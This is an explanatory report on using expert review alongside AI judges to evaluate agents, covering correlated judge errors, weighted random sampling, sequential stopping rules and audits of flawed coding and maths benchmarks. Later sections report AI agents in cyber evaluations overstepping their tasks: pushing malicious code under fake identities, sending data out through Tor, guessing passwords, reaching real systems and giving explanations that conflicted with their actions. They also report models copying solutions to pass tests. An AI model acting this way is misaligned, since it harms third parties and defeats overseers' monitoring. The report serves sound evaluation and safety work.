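effective panel size = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1) × correlation]

The average correlation between Kohli's nine judges was 0.391, so together they were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that a majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%.

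Different prompts and settings barely changed the correlation, and having the judges reason step by step raised it to 0.46. Using models from different companies is not a reliable fix either, because the three most correlated pairs of judges each came from two companies. People also disagreed about many of these sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But on the 179 sentence pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective size was still only 2.67.

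Several of those judges are now old, but newer judges' errors seem to overlap more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked three frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, to pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs. The three were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes them equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Five smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download, were right only 66% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.07 with those of the frontier models.

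Comparing a frontier judge with a weaker judge, rather than with a second frontier judge, would expose more of its errors, but experts would have to read about five times as many pairs to find them. By a rough calculation from these averages, one frontier judge would make about 800 errors in 10,000 such pairs. It would disagree with a second frontier judge on about 650 pairs, which would include about 320 of those errors. It would disagree with a typical open-weight judge on about 3,500 pairs, which would include about 440 of the errors.

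Confidence thresholds have the same weakness as disagreement rules. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied Jev, a model that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. They compared its 84 most confident errors on rating-scale questions with the verdicts of three ordinary AI judges on the same items. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the errors were independent.

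Where several people had rated those items, they had also disagreed about most of them, so the reference labels may be partly to blame. Cascades that started with Jev and passed doubtful items to one of the three AI judges often cut costs by more than half, but they were never more than 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge, even when the researchers chose the thresholds with hindsight. An expert would be a better fallback than another AI judge because she would not necessarily make the same errors, but a confidence threshold would not have sent her the items discussed above to correct.

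The system under test can share the judge's errors too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies. The team then marked models using other models' answers as the key. These judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers they also gave. They underrated more accurate models because they marked down correct answers to questions they got wrong.

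In targeted review, overrating bad answers is a worse problem than underrating good ones. If a judge wrongly marks down a good answer, the answer is flagged for an expert, who can correct the rating. But if the judge accepts a bad answer because it would have made the same mistake, no expert sees the answer.

Measured correlation can understate the risk that judges share errors. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference labels on pairs where a group of judges with a known bias had outvoted the rest. As they raised the share of reversed labels to 20%, the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective size of the ten-judge panel rose from 3.4 to 6.0. The panel looked more independent even as more of its majority verdicts were wrong. This test was artificial, but the same kind of failure appeared in unaltered data. On 104 of the 319 pairs that the panel's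 majority got wrong, leaving out one group of judges with similar errors would have produced the right answer.

Expert labels can help an evaluator build a better panel. In *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) add a judge only if it improves the panel's predictions of the human labels. Some judges join for every item and others only for certain kinds of item. On LLMBar, a test that includes deliberately misleading answers, this approach used about 3.5 judges per item and reached 73% accuracy, compared with 67% for all seven judges. On two other test sets it stopped at one judge. The labels have to include items on which the judges agree, because otherwise the evaluator cannot tell which judges make the same mistakes.

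### What reviewing the flags leaves out

Suppose the evaluator in the invented example can afford to have experts read all 1,000 flagged transcripts. They confirm 500 violations and clear the other 500. She now knows that exactly half of the judge's flags are right, and she can report that at least 5.0% of transcripts contain a violation. The other 90 of the 590 violations are in the unflagged transcripts, which nobody has read.

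If that pile contained 900 violations instead of 90, the true rate would be 14%, but the experts would still read the same 1,000 transcripts and confirm the same 500 violations. A third expert opinion on every flag would not change this, because the number of missed violations doesn't affect the flagged pile.

A second judge reduces the problem but does not solve it. If it had the same sensitivity and specificity as the first and missed violations independently, it would flag 76 of the 90 that the first missed, leaving 14. If the two judges' misses had a correlation of 0.56, like the errors of the three frontier judges above, it would flag only 34 and leave 56. That correlation comes from a different task, so the 56 is only an illustration. More importantly, the evaluator would not know whether 14, 56 or many more violations remained until someone read transcripts that neither judge had flagged.

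### Giving every item a chance of review

The solution is to favour doubtful items without excluding the rest. The evaluator gives every item a known chance of review that is greater than zero, and draws the items to be reviewed at random according to those chances. She then uses *inverse-probability weighting*, which divides each expert label by the item's chance of review:

estimated failure rate = (1 / number of items) × sum over reviewed items of (expert label / chance of review)

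The expert label is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A transcript with a 1-in-90 chance of review enters the sample in one of every 90 draws on average, and counts 90 times when it does. Its average count is therefore one, the same as if experts read everything. If every transcript has some chance of review and is weighted this way, the estimate is right on average, however badly the judge performs. If experts review only flagged transcripts, the estimate misses every failure the judge didn't flag.

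Suppose the evaluator has experts read 100 of the 1,000 flagged transcripts and 100 of the 9,000 unflagged ones. A typical result would look like this:

| | Chance of review | Weight | Violations found | Weighted violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1 in 10 | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| Unflagged | 1 in 90 | 90 | 1 | 90 |
| Total | | | 51 | 590 |

The weighted total gives the correct rate of 5.9%. Without the weights, she would report 51 violations in 200 transcripts, or 25.5%. She would also overstate the judge's sensitivity as 98% (50 of 51 violations) instead of 85% (500 of 590). A team that pools its escalated cases with a few random checks and then computes unweighted averages will make both mistakes.

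When every item in a group has the same chance of review, this weighting gives the stratified estimate from the previous section. It also works when the chance depends on the judge's confidence, the number of dissenting judges or how harmful a failure would be. Any items that must be reviewed, such as transcripts that the developer contests, get a chance of 1 and count once.

### What the random reviews cost

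Each review of an unflagged transcript leaves one fewer for flagged transcripts, where experts find violations fifty times as often. The table shows what different splits of the 200 reviews would achieve. The last column gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the number of missed violations if experts found none in the unflagged sample.

| Flagged / unflagged reviews | Violations found, on average | Standard error (points) | Missed violations still possible |
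|---|---|---|---|
| 200 / 0 | 100 | 0.4, but the estimate is 0.9 too low | 9,000 |
| 150 / 50 | 76 | 1.3 | about 520 |
| 100 / 100 | 51 | 1.0 | about 270 |
| 72 / 128 | 37 | 1.0 | about 210 |
| 20 / 180 | 12 | 1.3 | about 150 |

The split of 72 and 128 gives the most precise estimate of the violation rate, as calculated in the previous section. But an even split is almost as precise, with a standard error of 1.03 points instead of 0.99, and it finds 14 more violations. The even split looks like the better choice for an evaluator who wants both an estimate and a list of failures to fix.

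Reviewing a mix of flagged and unflagged transcripts still finds only about half as many violations as reading only flagged ones. If each transcript takes half an hour, experts spend 50 hours on the 100 unflagged ones, which costs about $5,550 at Mercor's average rate of $111 an hour, and find about one violation. A manager who judged the review by failures found per hour would probably cut the unflagged transcripts first.

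In this example, an evaluator who reviewed only flagged items would report a violation rate of about 5.0%. That is 0.9 points too low, which is no more than the typical error of the even split. But the estimate is close only by luck, because she would report the same 5.0% if the judge had missed 900 violations. Random reviews let her tell these two cases apart.

A sample of 100 gives only a rough idea of how many violations the judge missed. There is about a 37% chance that it contains none of the 90 missed violations, in which case the estimate would be about 5.0%. The estimate would be about 5.9% if the sample contained one and about 6.8% if it contained two. If the sample contains none, the usual margin of error is misleadingly small, and the evaluator should report the number in the last column instead. She can also use that number to choose a sample size. To rule out a violation rate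 above 1% among unflagged transcripts, experts would have to read about 300 of them without finding any violations.

A second judge also helps a little here. With the correlated judges described above, the second judge would flag 242 transcripts that the first passed, 34 of them violations. The evaluator could treat these disputed transcripts as a third group and have experts read 90 transcripts that the first judge flagged, 30 disputed ones and 80 that neither judge flagged. The experts would find about 50 violations, with a standard error of about 0.95 points. The gain over the even split is small because most of the missed violations are in the group that neither judge flagged.

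An evaluator can use all her expert reviews on flagged and disputed items if she only wants to correct individual verdicts, and will neither report a failure rate nor rely on the absence of a flag. This was the case in Jain and colleagues' study, where the goal was the most accurate set of ratings. Safety evaluations rarely meet these conditions, because people usually take a low number of flags as evidence that the system is safe.

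The weights are correct only if each item's recorded chance of selection is its real one. A computer should draw the sample, and the evaluator should save each item's chance before anyone starts reading. If experts skip long transcripts or swap dull ones for more interesting ones, the real chances differ from the recorded ones. The evaluator should also set a minimum chance for every item so that no single label gets an extreme weight.

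## How should review time be spent on rare and severe failures?

So far, every violation in the running example has counted the same. Suppose 587 of the 590 violations are minor, such as renaming a file the agent should have left alone, and in the other three the agent sent customers' records to an outside server. Without those three, the violation rate would be 5.87% instead of 5.90%, a difference that no sample of 200 could detect. But if one leak does as much harm as 1,000 minor violations, the three leaks account for 84% of the harm.

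A sampling plan that works well for estimating a rate can be poor at finding rare, severe failures. The split of 72 flagged and 128 unflagged reviews gave the most precise estimate, but it would miss all three leaks about 96% of the time if the judge flagged none of them. An evaluator worried about leaks should spend at least part of her budget on preventing harm, even if that makes her estimate of the average worse.

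### Choosing the next item to read

A simple rule ranks items by how much harm an hour of review is likely to prevent:

priority = (chance the judge is wrong × harm if it is wrong × chance the reviewer corrects it) / review time

The table applies it to two invented transcripts. A false alarm over a minor offence wastes some of a developer's time, which counts as one unit of harm. In the second transcript, a missed violation could be a leak.

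| | Flagged for a minor offence | Unflagged, but the agent could open customer records |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the judge is wrong | 50% | 1% |
| Harm if it is wrong | 1 | 1,000 |
| Chance the reviewer corrects it | 90% | 60% |
| Review time | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Priority (harm prevented per hour) | 5.4 | 12 |

The expert should read the unflagged transcript first, even though the judge is 50 times less likely to be wrong about it and it takes six times as long to read. The harm figures are guesses, but the order stays the same if a leak is at least 450 times as bad as a false alarm.

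The reviewer's chance of correcting the judge matters most in specialist fields. A general reviewer may not know whether a biology protocol in a transcript would work. If she would catch 5% of the judge's mistakes on such protocols and a biologist would catch 60%, the biologist would prevent 12 times as much harm per hour. That difference would justify paying the oncologist's rate of $500 an hour instead of Mercor's average of $111.

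The rule fails when the judge's confidence is wrong. Suppose the judge reports 99.95% confidence that the unflagged transcript is acceptable, and the evaluator uses that figure. The chance of error in the formula falls from 1% to 0.05%, and the priority falls from 12 to 0.6. The transcript then ranks below every minor flag and probably never reaches an expert. Since judges often make the same mistakes with high confidence, a second judge's confidence may not help. The evaluator should instead use error rates that experts have measured on similar transcripts, and stay cautious where experts have checked few of them.

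The estimate of harm can fail in the same way, because a judge that overlooked a leak will also rate the transcript as harmless. It is safer to base the estimate on facts that don't depend on the judge's reading, such as which files the agent could open and whether it had internet access. Dividing by review time pushes long runs down the list, even though an agent has more opportunity to do damage in a run that lasts for days. A reviewer can avoid this by first checking only the riskiest steps, such as outgoing connections, and reading the rest if something looks wrong.

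The evaluator could choose 100 transcripts by priority and draw the other 100 at random from the rest, so that every transcript has some chance of review.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose the experts read 128 random unflagged transcripts and find no violations. If a share *p* of a large pile are violations, the chance that *n* random items contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

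upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*. For 128 clean reviews it gives an upper bound of 2.3%, or about 210 missed violations, as shown in the previous section's table. The pile contains 90 violations, and even so, a sample of 128 would include none of them about 28% of the time.

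The bound assumes that the expert recognises every violation she reads. People often miss rare targets, so a more honest version divides by her sensitivity as well:

upper bound ≈ 3 / (*n* × reviewer's sensitivity)

If she catches 60% of violations, the 128 clean reviews still allow about 350.

For severe failures, even a rate of one in a thousand may be too high. The next table shows how many transcripts reviewers must check without finding a failure to rule out various failure rates in a very large pile. The figures are for perfect reviewers who take half an hour per transcript and cost $111 an hour.

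| Failure rate to rule out | Clean reviews | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 150 | $16,650 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 | $166,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 15,000 | about $1.7 million |

Some real failures are even rarer. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents involving real organisations, or about one in 47,000 runs. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have missed all three about 98% of the time. Reviewers would have had to read about 29,000 randomly chosen runs for an even chance of including at least one.

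Evaluators have to search for failures this rare by machine, and how much they can conclude from finding none depends on how well the search works. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, made an initial scan of its own evaluations after other organisations reported incidents. In August, METR (2026) said it had no evidence so far that agents had hacked third parties, and promised a more detailed update. If a scan catches half of such cases, finding none in *n* representative runs puts an upper bound of about 6/*n* on their rate. Evaluators can estimate the share a scan catches by planting known cases among the transcripts, provided these are as hard to spot as real ones.

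### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described a real case in its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026. AISI had tested seven models on simulated computer networks to see how well they could carry out cyberattacks. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent went beyond its task and acted against real people or organisations. In the worst run, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

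If the institute had relied on an expert reading 12 random runs, about a tenth of the total, she would have missed all ten bad runs about one time in three and the worst one nine times in ten. Finding any of the ten would probably have led to a wider search, in which case the relevant risk is that of missing them all. If reviewers only deal with the runs they read, the risk of missing the worst run also matters.

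Focusing on one model would have improved the odds. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the runs and that, by Anthropic's count, nine of those went out of scope. A random sample of 12 of those 43 runs would have missed all nine only about 4% of the time, but it would still have missed the worst run 72% of the time. Nobody could have been sure in advance that this was the right model to focus on.

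The first sign came from AISI's general security monitoring, not from the transcripts. On 28 July, the monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code proposal. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. They then reviewed all 122 runs, combining automated scans of the transcripts with manual analysis by experts.

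That order used the experts' time well, because an alarm that took little effort to run showed them where to start, and one confirmed case justified reading much more. But it was partly luck that the alarm went off. The behaviour had begun on 25 July, and AISI acknowledges that monitoring built for the evaluation could have caught it sooner. An agent that misbehaved over an ordinary connection might not have set off this alarm.

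AISI also began to look for cases it had missed. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026), it had by then scanned around 40,000 past transcripts containing close to four million messages. If the scan flagged only 1% of the transcripts and a person spent half an hour reading each, the review would take 200 hours. AISI also paused its highest-risk cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October it had added real-time monitoring and could resume most of its evaluation work.

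Reviewers of such runs should give more weight to what the agent did than to its explanation. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that AISI later found significant inconsistencies between the two.

### When to stop reading

An evaluator who checks the results after every review and stops once they look good will often stop on a lucky streak. If 4% of unflagged transcripts are violations, the first 25 she reads will all be clean about 36% of the time. She should therefore set the stopping rule before she starts.

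A *sequential test* lets her check after every review without this problem. Abraham Wald published the standard version in 1945. She first chooses an acceptable rate of missed violations, say 1% of the unflagged pile, and an unacceptable one, say 4%. She then keeps a running score that starts at zero:

- each violation adds ln(0.04/0.01), or 1.39
- each acceptable transcript subtracts ln(0.99/0.96), or 0.031

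If the score reaches 2.94, she stops and concludes that the judge misses too much. If it falls to −2.94, she stops and accepts the judge. The limits are ±ln(0.95/0.05), and they keep the chance of each kind of wrong conclusion to about 5%.

With these settings, 96 clean reviews in a row are enough to accept the judge. Each violation means she needs about 45 more clean ones. If the third violation turns up within the first 42 reviews, she can stop and reject the judge. On average the test takes roughly 100 to 170 reviews when the true rate is 1% or 4%, while a test with a fixed sample and the same error rates needs about 260. An individual test can run longer, so she needs to decide beforehand what to conclude if her 200 reviews run out.

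For rare failures, the test helps mostly by revealing problems early. When every review is clean, the number of reviews needed is about 3 divided by the gap between the two rates, so the test cannot certify a very low rate with fewer reviews than the rule of three requires. For leaks, it makes more sense to use a simpler stopping rule, under which one confirmed leak ends the counting and starts a search for others, much as the malicious code proposal did at AISI.

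Wald's test assumes every observation comes from the same source. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends it to a choice between a cheap AI judge and an expensive expert. The method, SCALE, keeps a similar running score. It sends each new item either straight to a person or to the judge first, and then sometimes on to a person. The judge's verdict also moves the score, but by less than an expert label does, because the judge may be wrong.

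The paper's main simulation tests whether the failure rate is 10% or 20%, using a judge with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. A violation confirmed by an expert adds 0.69 to the score, while a flag from the judge adds only 0.21. By the paper's formulas, an expert label in this setting provides five to seven times as much evidence, on average, on a flagged item as on an unflagged one. SCALE therefore assigns human reviews to the items where the judge's report leaves the most doubt about the answer that matters to the test.

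Obtaining an item and having the AI judge it each cost one unit in the simulation. The method has to choose and pay for its pool of items in advance. With both error rates limited to 1%, these were the expected costs in the worse of the two cases:

| Cost of one human label | SCALE's cost | Saving over the cheaper of people alone and AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 614 | none |
| 5 | not listed here | 20% |
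| 10 | 1,093 | 36% |
| 20 | not listed here | 21% |
| 50 | 2,020 | none |

The method uses mostly people when human review is cheap and almost only the AI when it is very expensive. The saving at a cost of 10 rose to 39% when the test had to be right 99.99% of the time.

These results apply less well to severe failures. Ham and colleagues assume that human labels are exact, and the rates they test are high. A $42 expert label also costs thousands of times as much as a one-cent judge score, a ratio well beyond the range in the table. If transcripts are also cheap, the method would probably rely almost entirely on the judge, and its conclusion would depend on how well the evaluator knew the judge's error rates.

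If the evaluator doesn't know the values the method needs, she has to estimate them with a pilot in which people label random items until they have enough failures and enough acceptable items. At a violation rate of 5.9%, finding 20 violations would take about 340 labels on average. The paper adds safety margins for errors in the pilot's estimates, but these make the main test longer. Even a correct result about the overall failure rate would not identify the worst failures.

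### Sampling what the judge passed

Lawyers had to decide when to stop reviewing documents long before AI agents produced transcripts. In a large US lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of documents for those relevant to the case. Software ranks the documents, people read the likely ones, and the rest go into a discard pile. Before the team stops, it can draw a random sample from that pile and count how many of the sampled documents are relevant. Lawyers call this an *elusion test*. It estimates the *elusion rate*, which is the share of documents in the discard pile that are relevant.

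The 9,000 unflagged transcripts are the running example's discard pile, with an elusion rate of 1%. A low rate on its own can be misleading. Suppose 100 of another set of 10,000 transcripts contain violations, and a very poor judge flags only ten transcripts, all of them correctly. It leaves 90 violations in a pile of 9,990, an elusion rate of 0.9%. That looks slightly better than the original judge's 1%, although the poor judge caught 10% of the violations and the original caught 85%. The evaluator has to combine the elusion rate with the number of violations found:

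sensitivity = violations found / (violations found + elusion rate × size of discard pile)

Some legal teams accept the discard pile only if a sample of it contains no document that could affect the outcome of the case. Finding one such document is enough to reopen the search. Evaluators could use the same rule for leaks, drawing the sample mainly from transcripts where the agent had dangerous access. The comparison is limited because courts generally expect a reasonable search and tolerate some missed documents, while whoever approves a model's release may not be able to tolerate one missed leak.

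### What developers and institutes report about their reading

The published accounts mostly describe AI models reading first and people following up, as in Anthropic's review of Opus 5's training episodes. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, took a similar approach when it looked for cheating in its evaluations. It had too many transcripts for people to read them all, so it used AI reviewers to help search.

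This is a reasonable way to find failures, but an outsider can't calculate a bound from it without knowing how many transcripts people read, how they chose them and how often the AI reader misses a known failure. Tests of the AI reader may also cover less than they seem to. In April 2026, Anthropic amended its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview to clarify that its adversarial testing had covered one key component of its monitoring system. Testing one component doesn't measure how often the whole system misses failures.

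Review before release is also limited by time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour review that Anthropic introduced before letting agents running the model work more widely inside the company. The most concerning behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use, partly because long runs on networked systems are hard to test in a day. An evaluator with 200 reviews available might therefore save some for the weeks after an agent starts work.

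Some organisations have turned to outside specialists after cyber incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that in three cases its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. Anthropic later signed an agreement for METR to investigate its incidents independently, initially for eight weeks. METR may read transcripts from before and after the incidents and talk to staff, who may share confidential information. AISI also plans to have METR review AISI's own incident.

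Access to transcripts from outside that period matters because incident reviews tend to concentrate on runs that already look bad. XenoSpectrum reports that after the AISI tests, Anthropic examined eight runs besides the worst one and found that Mythos 5 had repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password in six of them. Reviewing these runs helps explain the failures, but METR's specialists would need to spend part of the eight weeks on a random sample of the other runs to estimate how common the behaviour is.

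## When should experts check the test rather than the answers?

When an expert fixes a mistake in a question, an answer key or a scorer, she changes the score of every system that later takes the test, whereas correcting the verdict on one transcript changes only one score.

Suppose the 10,000 transcripts in the running example come from 100 scenarios, each run 100 times. In one scenario the instructions contradict each other, so the agent can't finish without breaking one of them. All 100 of its transcripts count as violations, about a sixth of the 590 violations in total. Dropping the scenario would lower the violation rate from 5.9% to 4.9%.

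The value of checking a test item depends on how often evaluators will reuse it:

verdicts corrected per hour = (chance the item is faulty × chance the expert notices × later verdicts the fault would spoil) / hours per check

If 5% of scenarios are faulty, each fault spoils 100 verdicts, and an expert who spends an hour checking a scenario notices 60% of the faults, then checking scenarios corrects an average of three verdicts an hour. Reading flagged transcripts, at half an hour each, corrects about one verdict an hour. If each scenario ran only ten times and nobody used it again, checking scenarios would correct 0.3 verdicts an hour, and the expert should read transcripts instead. Evaluators rarely know the fault rate in advance, but recent audits of well-known tests have found rates far above 5%.

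### Two audits of coding tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software-repair problems from open-source projects. A model gets a bug description and the unfixed code, and a program runs hidden tests on the model's repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve across 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any issue they raised.

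They found serious faults in at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the description didn't specify. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

Those 82 problems are 16.4% of the full 500, so the share for the whole test is at least that high. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had earlier been confident that it was between 5% and 10%. The audit gives no estimate for the other 362 problems. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to them because OpenAI chose problems that o3, a strong model, often failed, and unfair tests are more common among those. Since o3 consistently passed the rest, few of their tests can be impossible to pass, but some may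 accept incorrect code.

Experts had already screened this test in 2024, when three of them independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, more than 5,000 reviews in all, to choose its 500 problems. The later audit took at least 828 reviews, and its reviewers had an advantage because a strong model's failures showed them where to look.

Flawed problems also matter more as models improve. If 16.4% of problems reject every correct answer, the effect on a model's failures looks like this:

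| Success rate on sound problems | Reported score | Share of failures due to flawed problems |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42% | 28% |
| 80% | 67% | 50% |
| 95% | 79% | 80% |

The best reported score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9% at the time of the audit. The table oversimplifies in one respect, because some models passed tests that should have been nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 such tasks. In one of them, it drew on the project's later release notes in its reasoning to guess a parameter that the hidden tests required. OpenAI concluded that scores increasingly reflected what models had seen in training, and stopped reporting them.

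OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a harder test with 731 public tasks. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety also adopted it for its public dashboard, as *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

This time models did much of the searching. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and other models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each one several times, running tests and inspecting the surrounding code, and a researcher used their summaries to decide which tasks were broken, marking 200. Separately, five trained engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks, forming a view before they looked at the AI analysis. They marked 249 as broken, or 34.1% of the whole test.

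The engineers differed most from the agents and their supervisor over tests too weak to catch an incomplete repair. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents and their supervisor did so in 4.1%. A team that relied on the agents would therefore have fixed a larger share of the faults that lower models' scores than of the faults that raise them.

Neither route covered the 445 unflagged tasks, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher. It could also be lower, because the engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, which may have made them quicker to call a task broken. OpenAI could have checked both possibilities by mixing 60 randomly chosen unflagged tasks into the review. With five engineers reviewing each task, that would have added 300 reviews to the existing 1,430. If none of the 60 had been broken, the upper bound on broken tasks among the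 unflagged ones would have been about 5%, or 22 tasks.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an audit of the whole set and estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. That figure doesn't count weak tests, so the two estimates are roughly compatible. The author had reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and received no reply.

The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of its tasks are broken, passing every sound task would earn only 70%, so at least ten points of that score came from broken tasks. Weak tests could explain some of these passes, and memorised or copied solutions could explain others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test after catching some models copying solutions from the projects'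 histories.

### FrontierMath's wrong answers

Tests written by experts can have these flaws too. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians, and a typical one takes a researcher several hours. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and promised a thorough human review. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* listed 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

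Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". Models' rankings stayed similar after the correction, but all the scores rose. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* had reported that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the three easier tiers and 38% on the hardest. A newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko lists 82% and 59% for the model on the corrected version. The two sets of scores may come from different settings, so the corrections may not explain the whole difference.

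An evaluator who only wants to know which model is better could perhaps have skipped this audit. But the difference between half right and four-fifths right matters a great deal when a decision depends on the score itself, such as whether a model can do research mathematics at all.

Hard tests may contain more faulty answer keys because of how people select the questions. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 100 research-level questions by 49 mathematicians. Contributors could submit a question only if at most three of five AI models answered it correctly. A filter like this keeps out easy questions, but a question with a wrong key almost always gets through, since every model that finds the right answer is marked wrong. Any team that selects questions this way should expect a higher share of wrong keys in the final set than in the original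 pool, and should have experts check the keys in the final set.

### Code that passes the tests but fails review

Reviewers can find tests that are too strict by auditing failed problems, but they have to read work that passed to find tests that are too lenient. METR has reviewed passing work twice.

METR's *Research Update* covers 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. They estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four that passed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers, and METR describes their time estimates as very rough.

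The second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), had four real maintainers, from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, review 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes). The pull requests came from five models and covered 95 of the test's 500 problems. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written the code. They knew it had passed automatic tests, but they couldn't run the projects' usual checks themselves. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly.

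Maintainers disagree with each other, so their verdicts needed a baseline. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI code that passed the tests. On average, scores based on their decisions were 24 percentage points lower than the automated scores.

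Some rejections were only about style, but others were for code that broke something else or didn't fix the bug. Unlike most human contributors, the agents had one attempt and no feedback, so the result is more useful for interpreting the score than for judging what the models could achieve. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better.

OpenAI found unfair tests in most of the problems it audited. METR also had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected valid code. With so few problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 18%. The two results could both be right because the teams asked different questions. OpenAI's engineers asked whether a test could reject a correct repair, while the maintainers asked whether they would merge a particular change.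 The maintainers could turn down a change that had failed an unfair test because the code was also bad.

The maintainers read individual answers, and METR used their verdicts to check the test suite that scored them. Validating an automated judge works the same way, and in both cases the result goes out of date when new models write different kinds of code.

### Impossible tasks and missing baselines

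ExploitGym contains 898 cyberattack tasks based on real software vulnerabilities. The agent has to use a given flaw to take control of a computer system and retrieve a secret code that proves it succeeded. An estimated 30% to 40% of the targets, or roughly 270 to 360 tasks, could not be exploited in the way the task required. An agent that beat every feasible target would then score only 60% to 70%, and a reader might mistake that for a limit on its abilities. In a test of dangerous capabilities, underestimating an agent is worse than overestimating it. An impossible task also leaves a persistent agent with only shortcuts to try, and the ExploitGym runs led to an investigation that took far more reading than a check of the targets.

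Checking whether a task is feasible takes rare skills. An expert can prove that a task is possible by building a working attack, but giving up after a day is only weak evidence that it's impossible. Evaluators who can't settle every case could at least mark the tasks that someone has solved and report the score on those separately. For the Leipzig questions, contributors had to write out a full solution after entering their answer, and several found a mistake of their own while doing so.

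Evaluators also need experts to show how hard a task is for people. METR's *time horizon* for a model is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. An error in the human time for one task affects every model's horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or longer, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of those. For tasks without reliable measurements, METR uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

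Having one person attempt each of the other 26 tasks would take at least 208 hours and cost about $23,000 at Mercor's average rate of $111 an hour. That is a lot for 26 measurements, and some of the attempts would fail. But the longest tasks matter most for the newest models, and METR has the fewest measurements of them.

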